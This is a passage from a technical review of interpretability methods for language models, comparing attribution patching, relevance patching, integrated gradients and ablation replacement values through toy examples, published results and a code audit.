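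Part of this saving comes from computing the correction for all heads at once and reading off each head's part of the product Hδ. However, each head's correction then includes its interactions with other heads. In the toy example, if all components change together, C's part of the second-order term is +6 instead of +3, because half of it comes from the interaction with B. The corrected estimate for C would be 0, although removing C alone lowers the output by 3. Getting +3 requires a separate product in which only C changes.

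### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) present GUIDED-AP, a method that measures a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for the others. On a single prompt, it works as follows.

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
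2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups.
3. Find the median error in this sample and use it to shift the estimates of all the unmeasured neurons.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates and use their exact values.

The shift helps because many neurons' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. The sample has to include neurons with small estimates too. A shift based only on the neurons with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings.

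In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, GUIDED-AP had a lower average error than spending the same computing time on measuring the components with the largest estimates and leaving the other estimates uncorrected. The error was 17% lower on the John-and-Mary task, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. The reductions were similar on two larger models, at 11% to 24%.

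These reductions are in an error that was already small. In a comparison on 30 prompts per task, the errors of plain attribution patching totaled only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the measured effects. But small errors with the same sign accumulate when an analyst sums the scores of thousands of neurons, so they can matter more for a module's total share than for any single neuron.

The same comparison gives a rare measurement of what each method costs in practice. The table shows the results for factual completion in Gemma-2-9B.

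| Method | Neurons measured or individually corrected | Seconds per layer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | None | 0.28 | 1.83% |
| GUIDED-AP | 256, with the rest shifted | 1.30 | 1.23% |
| One-step second-order correction | 256 | 18.7 | 1.76% |
| Exact measurement | All 14,336 | 53.4 | 0% |
| One-at-a-time IG, 8 points | 256 | 146.6 | 1.76% |
| Five-step second-order correction | 256 | 169.2 | 1.76% |

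The derivative methods have similar remaining errors because they corrected only 256 neurons and left the others at their original estimates. Their running times are more informative, since correcting 256 neurons with IG took almost three times as long as measuring all 14,336 exactly.

Exact measurements need only forward passes, and a processor can run many of them at once. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one second-order product took as long as about 15 exact measurements. Counting passes can therefore understate how long gradient methods take. Plain attribution patching is still far faster than any other method, but when its estimates need correcting, exact measurement may be faster than correcting them.

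GUIDED-AP can also use measurements from earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new ones. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each of three tasks, using the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each head they had measured, they calculated the average error of the estimates and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%, without any measurements on the new prompts.

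This larger improvement applies to a head's average effect across many prompts, so it doesn't help much to explain one particular answer. It also wasn't consistent across tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B on the John-and-Mary task, the correction increased the error by 52%. The researchers had mostly measured heads on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical of the same heads on other prompts. Even where the correction helped, they project that it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to offset the computation used for the initial measurements.

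### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes credit backwards through a network using a separate rule for each type of layer. The new method, called relevance patching, multiplies the change in activation by this coefficient.

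The rules treat some parts of the calculation as constants, such as the number by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and the rule for GELU also treats this factor as a constant.

Suppose the input to a GELU is 1, so its output is 0.84. An ablation that sets the input to 0 lowers the output to 0, a drop of 0.84. Attribution patching uses the gradient at 1, which is 1.08, so it predicts a drop of 1.08. The relevance rule uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.84, so it predicts the correct drop. For a single GELU, this rule is always exact when the replacement value is zero, but not for other replacement values.

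Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and relevance patching on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts in eight models, with the logit difference as the output measure. The table gives each method's correlation with measured activation patching for four of the models. Each cell lists attribution patching first, then relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
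|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Relevance patching had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. Relevance patching improved most on attribution patching for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching is especially unreliable for the first MLP block, which acts almost as an extension of the token embedding. A large error in one influential block can lower the correlation for the whole model.

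Relevance patching did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Its correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 there mean that it explained at most 39% of the variance in the measured effects. As with COAR, even a correlation near 1 doesn't establish that the scores would give correct percentages. Zhang and Wang excluded relevance patching because it works at a different granularity, so their comparison doesn't show whether it is more accurate than a second-order correction.

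In a separate test on Pythia-70M, relevance patching was about as good as ten-step IG at finding the internal features that handle subject-verb agreement, and it needed far fewer passes. The test evaluated whole sets of features, not individual scores.

### When estimates run opposite to measured effects

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a more serious failure. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, in five separate runs. In each trained model, he replaced each of the eight attention heads and two MLP blocks with its mean value and measured the change in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

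Across the five versions, the correlations between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. With only ten components per version, the exact correlations are uncertain, but none is high enough to be useful. In a test on the six blocks of a trained Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small.

McCann attributes this to the small, noisy gradients of a fully trained model. The argument can be made precise for zero ablation, where attribution patching estimates a component's effect on the average loss from how the loss changes when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Training can make the same change by rescaling the component's weights, and it converges when such adjustments no longer lower the loss. The estimate is then close to zero for every component, even one whose removal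 would greatly increase the loss. The same holds for mean ablation if the component also has a trainable bias, as the blocks of Pythia do.

This argument applies to the average loss on data like the training data. Training doesn't directly minimise the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on a chosen set of prompts, so the gradient of that difference needn't be zero. This probably explains why attribution patching can work well on the John-and-Mary task and fail completely in McCann's experiments. Attribution patching is a poor choice for estimating how much each component contributes to a model's overall loss.

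McCann replaced it with one-at-a-time IG. With 32 points, the correlation rose above 0.9995 in all five bracket models and to 0.98 in Pythia-70M. As he acknowledges, the two measures are mathematically identical apart from numerical error. Their agreement shows that 32 points were enough, but it isn't independent evidence that IG identifies the important components. Removing the ten components directly would have given the same answer with fewer passes.

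### Ablation, IG and SHAP side by side

None of these studies of attribution patching tests SHAP scores for internal components. When Shah and colleagues evaluated COAR, they compared single removal with two scores based on integrated gradients, but they didn't include SHAP either.

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, to recognise cognitive impairment from text descriptions of patients' test results and medical data. They then scored the activations of its last layer with six methods, including ablation, conductance, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP. Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP values by averaging gradients over noisy versions of the input and several reference points.

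The comparison covered two properties, sparseness and stability. Sparseness is high when a few units receive most of the credit. Stability is high when small changes in the input or output cause only small changes in the scores. In the task with three diagnostic groups, ablation gave the sparsest scores, at about 0.52 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was less stable than some of the other methods. IG and Gradient SHAP were very similar, with sparseness of 0.430 and 0.433 for healthy patients in the two-group task.

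The researchers also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This lowered sparseness to 0.064 for IG and 0.134 for Gradient SHAP. Both methods' stability scores barely changed across patient groups and datasets, with or without the autoencoder, so these measures may not be sensitive enough to distinguish the methods.

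Neither sparsity nor stability shows whether a score is correct. A method that gave A all 10 units of the toy network's output on every input would be perfectly sparse and stable. Mamalakis and colleagues calculated ablation effects for the layer, but they rated these as another set of scores and didn't test how well IG or SHAP predicted them. Their study therefore provides no evidence about which method best predicts the effects of removal.

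Such a test would also need careful interpretation. For example, an accurate SHAP estimate for D would count as an error, because removing D alone has no effect.

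## Experiments that change the replacement value

The size of an ablation effect depends on what replaces the component's normal value. The toy calculations so far set ablated components to 0. Using a different replacement value can also change which component has the largest effect.

### What each replacement removes

Let a(x) be a component's value on prompt x. In the table, x′ is another prompt, and π(x) is x with one relevant detail changed.

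| Replacement | Value used instead of a(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does everything the component adds do to the output? |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over a reference set | What does the component's departure from its average do? |
| Resampled | a(x′) for a random x′ | What happens if the component responds to an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)) | How much does the component's response to the changed detail matter? |
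| Noised | a(x) plus random noise | How sensitive is the output to errors in the component's value? |
| Optimised constant | The constant with the lowest average loss over a set of prompts | How well could the model do if the component carried no information about the prompt? |

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the difference between the first two by splitting a head's output into two parts:

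a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is its deviation from that average on prompt x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If a head adds the same vector on every prompt, mean ablation leaves the model's output unchanged, but zero ablation can change it a lot.

The same distinction applies to pruning, which deletes parts of a model to make it smaller. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, because components only add to the residual stream. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a fixed bias term.

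Counterfactual replacement removes even less, and what it removes depends on the matched prompt. Suppose a head responds when a sentence calls for a person's name. If the matched prompt differs only in its names, the head's value is the same in both prompts and its effect is zero. If the matched prompt calls for a place instead, the effect may be large. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend testing several matched prompts for this reason.

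### A reversal in the toy network

Suppose that, over a reference set, A averages 0.2, B averages 0.9, and C, D and E each average 0.5. On the input of interest, all five still equal 1, so the clean output is 10. Setting A to its mean lowers 2A from 2 to 0.4. Setting B to its mean lowers 3BC² from 3 to 2.7, and setting C to its mean lowers the same term to 0.75. Setting D or E to its mean leaves D + E at 1.5, still above the cap.

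| Component | Mean | Effect, zero replacement | Effect, mean replacement | Share of gap, zero | Share of gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 20% | 41% |
| B | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 | 30% | 8% |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 30% | 57% |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | 8 | 4.15 | 80% | 106% |

The gap in the last column is 3.925, because setting all five components to their means gives an output of 6.075.

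B has a larger effect than A under zero replacement but a smaller one under mean replacement. B is usually close to 1, as it is on this input, so mean replacement barely changes it, whereas A is usually much lower than it is here and changes more. Zero replacement also removes what B supplies on almost every input, so B's measured effect includes that contribution.

D and E score zero in both cases, but for different reasons. When only one is set to zero, the other still supplies all 5 units. When both are set to their means, D + E still equals 1, so the reference run already includes those 5 units. Even a complete method such as the Shapley value would give D and E zero here, because it divides only the gap between the original and reference outputs. The mean-replacement scores therefore leave half of the output of 10 unexplained.

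### Deleting information and inserting misleading information

A replacement can damage a model's predictions by removing information that later layers depend on, which Li and Janson call deletion, or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell its two possible inputs apart. On the first input, it gives the first label a probability of 1. If the component's information were missing, a sensible output would be 50% for each label. They measure the loss as the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. In this case it would be log 2, or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead replaces the component's value with its value from the second input, the classifier receives false information and puts all its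 probability on the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

Spoofing can also occur when the replacement conflicts with the other components' values. Even values from normal runs can combine in ways that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case, in which all the natural activations of some class lie within a fixed distance of a centre. If the centre is (0, 0) and the distance is 1, the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both within the natural range. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the centre and therefore outside that range. With enough such swaps, some results are certain to fall outside it.

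Li and Janson don't consider an unnatural combination of neuron values a sufficient reason to reject an intervention. A neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing nearly any component on its own creates such a combination. This is harmless if later layers respond to the new value as they would to the old one. An entirely natural value can also mislead, as in the classifier example. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also separates harmful departures from natural values from harmless ones, and tests detectors on interventions whose correct classification is known.

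Training with dropout would make a model learn to treat zero as "no information", so setting a component to zero would truly represent its absence. But Li and Janson note that dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components. The zero-ablation scores would then be more accurate, but they would describe a different, more redundant model.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson define their optimised constant as follows:

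a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when a replaces a(x)

The paper compares a* with other replacements that contain no information about the current prompt, such as zero, mean and resampled values. Noised and counterfactual values don't qualify because they still depend on the prompt. Among the replacements that qualify, a* provably gives the lowest average loss.

1. For every constant a, let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when a replaces the component's value.
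2. If a replacement is drawn at random, independently of the prompt, its expected loss is an average of g over the possible draws.
3. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.
4. By definition, a* gives the smallest value of g.

For example, if two possible replacements have average losses of 0.3 and 0.5, choosing between them by coin flip gives an average loss of 0.4, while always using the first gives 0.3. The replacement must not depend on the prompt, because otherwise copying the component's own value for each prompt would give a loss of zero.

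Each of these replacements deletes all the information the component carried about the prompt. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

The mean is the optimal constant when the output is linear in the component and the loss is squared error. The toy network isn't linear in C. Suppose C is 0 on half of all inputs and 1 on the other half, independently of B. Its mean is 0.5, but the average of C² is also 0.5, so the constant with the lowest squared error is √0.5, or about 0.71. Ablating C with this constant changes the output on the input of interest by 1.5 units, compared with 2.25 when using the mean.

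No formula gives the best constant for a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on every head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the John-and-Mary task. The table compares the resulting losses with those from other replacements. The counterfactual prompts contained random, distinct names, and the "counterfactual mean" is the average over such prompts.

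| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimised constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Li and Janson's reasoning implies that, for the median component, spoofing causes almost nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation and two thirds of the loss from mean ablation.

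The correlation of 0.907 is weaker evidence for the optimal constant than it looks, because counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods but argue that their own may be better. The two methods agree much less on the size of the effects than on their order. The losses are similar for the median component, but the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss, so a minority of components must have far larger effects under counterfactual replacement.

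The prompts differ in sentence structure, so a resampled value often comes from a different kind of word at the same position, which raises the loss. In the greater-than task, where all the prompts share one template, resampling does much less damage.

Means can cause the opposite problem by leaking information. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position, but pooled the late positions. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so a separate mean there would identify that prompt.

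Counterfactual replacement needs two prompts whose words line up. "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of" don't line up, because "not" shifts every word after it. Using a single constant for all positions avoids this problem, which is one of Li and Janson's main arguments for using their method beyond artificial tasks.

The method has two limitations for explaining a single output. First, it needs a set of prompts, because the best constant for a single prompt would be the component's own value, which would give every component an effect of zero. Second, if an analyst trains the constants on many prompts and then records the change in logit difference on one of them, the proof doesn't guarantee that this change will be smaller than under zero or mean ablation.

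The second limitation, which Li and Janson acknowledge, is that an optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the model wasn't using before. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. But the John-and-Mary task has backup heads. If a constant caused these heads to compensate fully for the replaced head, the loss would be low and the score would understate what the replaced head does in a normal run.

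### Noise and token swaps

Early studies of factual recall often corrupted the prompt with noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping tokens. To corrupt the prompt with noise, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the crucial tokens, with a scale of three times the embeddings' standard deviation. To swap tokens, they replaced a crucial token with another real one, such as a different name. They found that the choice of method could change which parts of a model appeared important.

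A swap produces an ordinary prompt, whereas a noised embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary. The type of corruption also affects how to measure the output. A swapped prompt has its own correct answer, so the natural measure is the difference between the logits of the two answers. Noising provides no second answer, so to compare the methods fairly, Zhang and Nanda had to use the swapped prompt's answer as the wrong answer. They recommended swaps, and counterfactual replacement became the usual choice for tasks with a fixed template.

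Li and Janson later compared noise with an optimised constant on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The intact model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing them with the constant lowered it to 8.7%. They had trained the constant to reduce the model's performance as little as possible, so the higher probability with noise suggests that the noised embeddings still contained information about the subject.

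They then restored the normal outputs at the last token, five neighbouring attention layers at a time. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, the best group recovered 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore concentrates the credit in fewer layers. Li and Janson interpret this as better localisation, but a more concentrated result isn't necessarily more accurate.

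Noise is better suited to studying gradual damage. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged a vision-language model to see whether it would make the same picture-naming mistakes as stroke patients. They multiplied selected weights by 1 + ε, where ε is random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2. Even a standard deviation of 1.1 reverses the sign of about 18% of the selected weights. They ran each of their 4,000 settings with 50 random seeds. Such an experiment shows how errors change as damage increases, but it doesn't measure how much the original weights contributed to an answer.

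### All the connections of a fly-vision model

Testing every component of a large language model under several replacements takes a lot of compute. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) ran these tests on a much smaller network, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows an anatomical map. Researchers had trained the model to estimate motion in films. It has 604 classes of connection, each linking one type of cell to another, and Dhawan ablated each class separately in ten trained versions.

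The experiment covered two responses, one to a moving striped pattern and one to a pattern whose contrast inverts at each step. Dhawan replaced the current through a connection with zero, with an average current, or with the current recorded during the other response.

Dhawan first replaced each connection's current with its average over the film the model was watching. This average still contained information about the film, even without the current's variation over time. Small sets of connections seemed able to reproduce the model's behaviour when same-film averages replaced the currents in all the others. But 13 of 16 such sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the replacement values were supplying the missing information. Dhawan therefore used averages from films with other directions of motion, called held-out means, for the main results.

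The two kinds of mean gave similar lists of the 20 most important connections, which shared an average of 16.1 connections for the first response and 15.5 for the second. The lists for zero, held-out mean and counterfactual replacement were much less similar. On average, all three shared only 6.6 connections for the first response and 5.3 for the second.

Dhawan then tested first-order scores, which work like attribution patching. For a replacement value r, the score is

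slope × (actual current − r)

A score for zero replacement uses a component's whole current activation, while a score for mean replacement uses only the activation's difference from its mean. In the toy network, the zero-replacement scores (gradient × activation) are 2, 3 and 6 for A, B and C. The mean-replacement scores are 1.6, 0.3 and 3, which are much closer to the measured effects of mean replacement: 1.6, 0.3 and 2.25. The zero-replacement scores also rank B above A, although replacing A with its mean has the larger effect.

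The same mismatch had a large effect in the fly model. The table gives averages over the ten versions and two responses. AUROC is the probability that a connection in the measured top 20 scores higher than one outside it.

| Score built for | Removal measured with | Rank correlation, all 604 | AUROC, top 20 | Share of top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.126 | 0.933 | 49% |
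| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.872 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Zero | Counterfactual | 0.123 | 0.943 | 48% |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.788 | 0.961 | 57% |

Scores computed with zero as the replacement value are nearly useless for ranking the effects of replacing connections with their held-out means, but they find the top 20 connections almost as well as they do for zero replacement. One likely reason is that a very strong connection carries both a large steady current and large variations around it, so removing either part matters. The balance between the two parts varies more among the other connections. A connection with a large but constant current has a sizeable effect under zero replacement and almost none under mean replacement, so it can move hundreds of places in the ranking.

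Rank correlation counts ordering errors among all 604 connections, while AUROC ignores the order within the top 20 and within the other 584. But the disagreement also extends to connections with more than negligible effects. Among the top 100 connections by measured effect, the correlation was only 0.132 for scores built for zero, compared with 0.783 for scores built for the held-out mean.

The top 20 connections are stable only relative to the rest. An AUROC of 0.933 means that, on average, about 39 of the 584 less important connections score higher than a member of the top 20. The scores are good enough to shortlist connections for exact measurement, but not to assign percentages.

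Integrated gradients did worse than the first-order score even when Dhawan built it for the held-out mean, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the two responses. This is probably largely because its path changed all 604 connections together, while each measurement changed only one.

### Checks on language models

Zero and mean replacement should give nearly the same results when a component's mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It identifies the 1% of a model's units that respond most strongly to a grammatical rule, ablates them and measures the drop in accuracy. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the drops from zero and mean replacement correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. Mean activations were close to zero in the first five models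 but often not in GPT-2.

The means in that study may hide differences between units, because the paper describes them as averages over all units in all layers. Positive and negative values can cancel in such an average, so it can be near zero even if many units' values are not. Near-perfect agreement would then show only that replacing units with 0 has much the same effect as replacing them with 0.0001.

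Weights usually centre on zero too, so replacing them with their overall mean has nearly the same effect as zeroing them. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing damaged weights with setting them to the mean of the whole weight matrix, of their row or of their column. Relative to zeroing, the KL divergence typically changed by about 2% with the whole-matrix mean, 17% with row means and 55% with column means. "The mean" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher specifies what was averaged.

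Other checks retested components that had large effects under one replacement, using a different one. Bair and colleagues used mean ablation on the five maths heads they had found with zero ablation in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 under zero ablation. On an arithmetic test, the drops were 55.4 and 60.2 points, while a measure of general ability fell by 1.0 point in both cases. These heads matter under either replacement, but the test doesn't show whether a search with mean ablation would have found the same five.

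In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They then replaced those neurons' values with values from an alternative version of the problem. Average accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Because the difference is about tenfold, the finding that these neurons matter more within their own domain can hold even if the choice of replacement value considerably changes individual neurons' scores.

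Rankings of individual heads appear to be more sensitive to the replacement value. Gong and colleagues tested how well different methods rank the heads of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. Ranking heads by removing one at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with random values that matched each head's mean and spread, and 0.753 with means. They report that their own ranking, which is based on each head's effect after others are removed, stayed stable across all four. When they used random values, they drew one replacement per head and used it both before and after removing the other heads, so that a difference between two draws could not be mistaken for a change in the head's effect. Scores for whole sets of heads also vary, and *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that they were less consistent under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

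Park and colleagues compared two groups of heads in a small reasoning model, one that became active through extra training on reasoning and one from the original model. In a pilot, mean-ablating five heads from either group lowered the model's score on a maths competition from about 60 to about 50. They chose zero ablation for the main study, partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished the groups.

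This is a questionable reason to prefer a replacement, because the two groups might be equally important. Park and colleagues also give a better reason, which is that long reasoning problems vary so much that a suitable reference set is hard to build. They limit their conclusion to what happens when the heads are switched off completely. But zeroing can damage a model's general abilities. When they zeroed a third group of heads, identified using trivia questions, the small model scored 0 on all four tests, which may show that it no longer worked at all rather than that those heads specialise in reasoning. In a larger model, zeroing the corresponding group raised the score on one of those tests from 40 to 50.

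Ahmad and colleagues explain some of this variation by treating each replacement as a dose. They compare a neuron's values on a matched true and false statement. If m is the midpoint of the two values, Δ is the difference between them and v is the replacement value, then

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 2.5 and the difference is 1. Replacing the neuron's value with 2 gives a dose of 1, which makes the true statement look false to later layers. Replacing it with 2.5 gives a dose of 0, which favours neither. Replacing it with zero, which is meant to remove the neuron, gives a dose of 5. That is five times as far from neutral as the value on the false statement, so later layers receive a very strong signal that the statement is false.

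A mean over equal numbers of true and false statements is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair. If the mean is 0.1 below a pair's midpoint, the dose is 0.2 when the two values differ by 1, but 2 when they differ by 0.1. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that studies using zero, mean or resampled values apply different doses without choosing them. Later layers can therefore seem to compensate differently from study to study, even if they always respond in the same way.

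### One canonical replacement or several questions

Li and Janson make the strongest case for a single standard. They ask how well the model could have performed a task without the component's information. Replacing the component's output with the optimal constant measures this by definition, and any other replacement that ignores the prompt adds avoidable damage. Their argument is convincing for deciding whether a task depends on the information in a component.

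Dhawan takes the opposite view, that each replacement defines a different causal question. The fly-model results support this, because first-order scores were fairly accurate for all three replacements when their formula used the same replacement as the ablation. The low correlations therefore came from comparing results for different replacements.

The second view is more persuasive for dividing up a single output. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every prompt, and this vector raises the logit of "Mary" by 1. Replacing the head's output with zero lowers the logit by 1. Replacing it with its mean changes nothing, and an optimised constant could also reproduce the output exactly. Zero replacement correctly shows that the logit would be lower without the head's output, while the other two methods correctly show that the head carries no information about this prompt. Li and Janson accept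 that there may be no rigorous way to prove that one measure of importance is the correct one.

Some replacements still suit a given question better than others. An average from the same input is a poor choice for removing a component's information about that input, because the average still contains some of it. A value from a random sentence with a different structure isn't a good choice for measuring lost information either, since much of the measured loss may come from words that don't line up between the two sentences.

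## Audits of code, output measure and sample

Two teams can ablate the same heads of the same model with the same replacement value and still rank those heads differently. Their code may intervene at different points in the network, they may measure the output differently, or they may use different prompts.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a coding error of this sort while checking an existing ablation program for GPT-2 small. In this model, each head produces 64 numbers at every token position. The attention module joins the results of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies it by the output matrix, and returns a new list of 768. The program tried to remove head 0 by setting the first 64 numbers of the returned list to zero, head 1 by zeroing the next 64, and so on. But the matrix has already mixed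 the heads, so no group of 64 numbers in the returned list belongs to a single head.

A module with two heads shows what goes wrong. Suppose each head produces a single number, which is 1 in both cases, and the output matrix turns these into two channels:

channel 1 = head 1 + head 2

channel 2 = 5 × head 1 − head 2

Let the output measure be the sum of the two channels.

1. In the clean run, the channels are 2 and 4, so the output is 6.
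2. The correct ablation of head 1 sets its number to 0 before the multiplication. The channels become 1 and −1, the output is 0, and the effect is 6.
3. The correct ablation of head 2 gives channels of 1 and 5. The output is still 6, so the effect is 0.
4. The faulty ablation of "head 1" sets channel 1 to 0 after the multiplication. This leaves an output of 4, so the effect is 2.
5. The faulty ablation of "head 2" sets channel 2 to 0. This leaves an output of 2, so the effect is 4.

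The faulty program ranks head 2 above head 1, although removing head 2 changes nothing. Both pairs of effects total 6, so checking that the scores add up wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model sees four common words, a full stop, and then the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the faulty and correct effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In the smaller model DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

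The faulty version of the code also changes the output, so a changed output doesn't prove that the code works. Huang's tests check that the program zeroes the chosen head's numbers before they are multiplied by the output matrix, leaves every other head's numbers alone, and restores the original output when the intervention ends. Another good test is to zero the head's block of the output matrix instead, which should give exactly the same result.

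Rounding can also distort a ranking. *HydraHead* (2026), which ranks attention heads by activation patching, uses the 16-bit format fp16 because the coarser bf16 can give different heads the same score. Around 18, fp16 stores numbers in steps of about 0.016 and bf16 in steps of 0.125. In bf16, the logit of 18.09 for "Mary" becomes 18.125. If removing one head lowers the unrounded logit by 0.04 and removing another lowers it by 0.10, both results round to 18, so both heads score 0.125. A head with an effect of 0.02 scores zero.

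### What the output measure can register

Adding the same constant c to every logit changes the plain logit of "Mary" but not the prediction, because it multiplies every exponential by e^c, which cancels when the model divides by the total. A weighted sum of logits stays the same only if the weights add up to zero, as the +1 and −1 of the logit difference do. A head's percentage of the plain logit therefore depends on c. A head that raised only the "Mary" logit by 2 would account for 11% of its value of 18.09, but for 7% if the model added 10 to every logit and so raised that value to 28.09.

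Such a constant doesn't affect probabilities either, but they cause a different problem. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two heads that don't interact each add 3 to the logit difference in favour of the correct one. Without the two heads, the difference is 0. The last column of the table divides the effect of removing one head by the effect of removing both.

| Output measure | Both heads on | One removed | Both removed | Share per head |
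|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Probability of correct answer | 99.8% | 95.3% | 50% | 9% |
| Log-probability of correct answer | −0.002 | −0.049 | −0.693 | 7% |
| Correct answer ranked first | Yes | Yes | Tie | 0% |

The probability has levelled off near 100%, so either head is enough to keep it high. For this reason alone, measuring by probability makes the two heads look like backups for each other, as D and E are in the toy network.

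Accuracy loses even more information. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its score. On the copying task it got 99.5% right with an average log-probability of −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%, so an ablation could remove much of the model's confidence without changing its top guess. Huang used log-probability for this reason, and it worked well on both tasks. But log-probability also changes little when the model is nearly certain, as the table shows, so it would be a worse choice for a prompt with a very easy answer.

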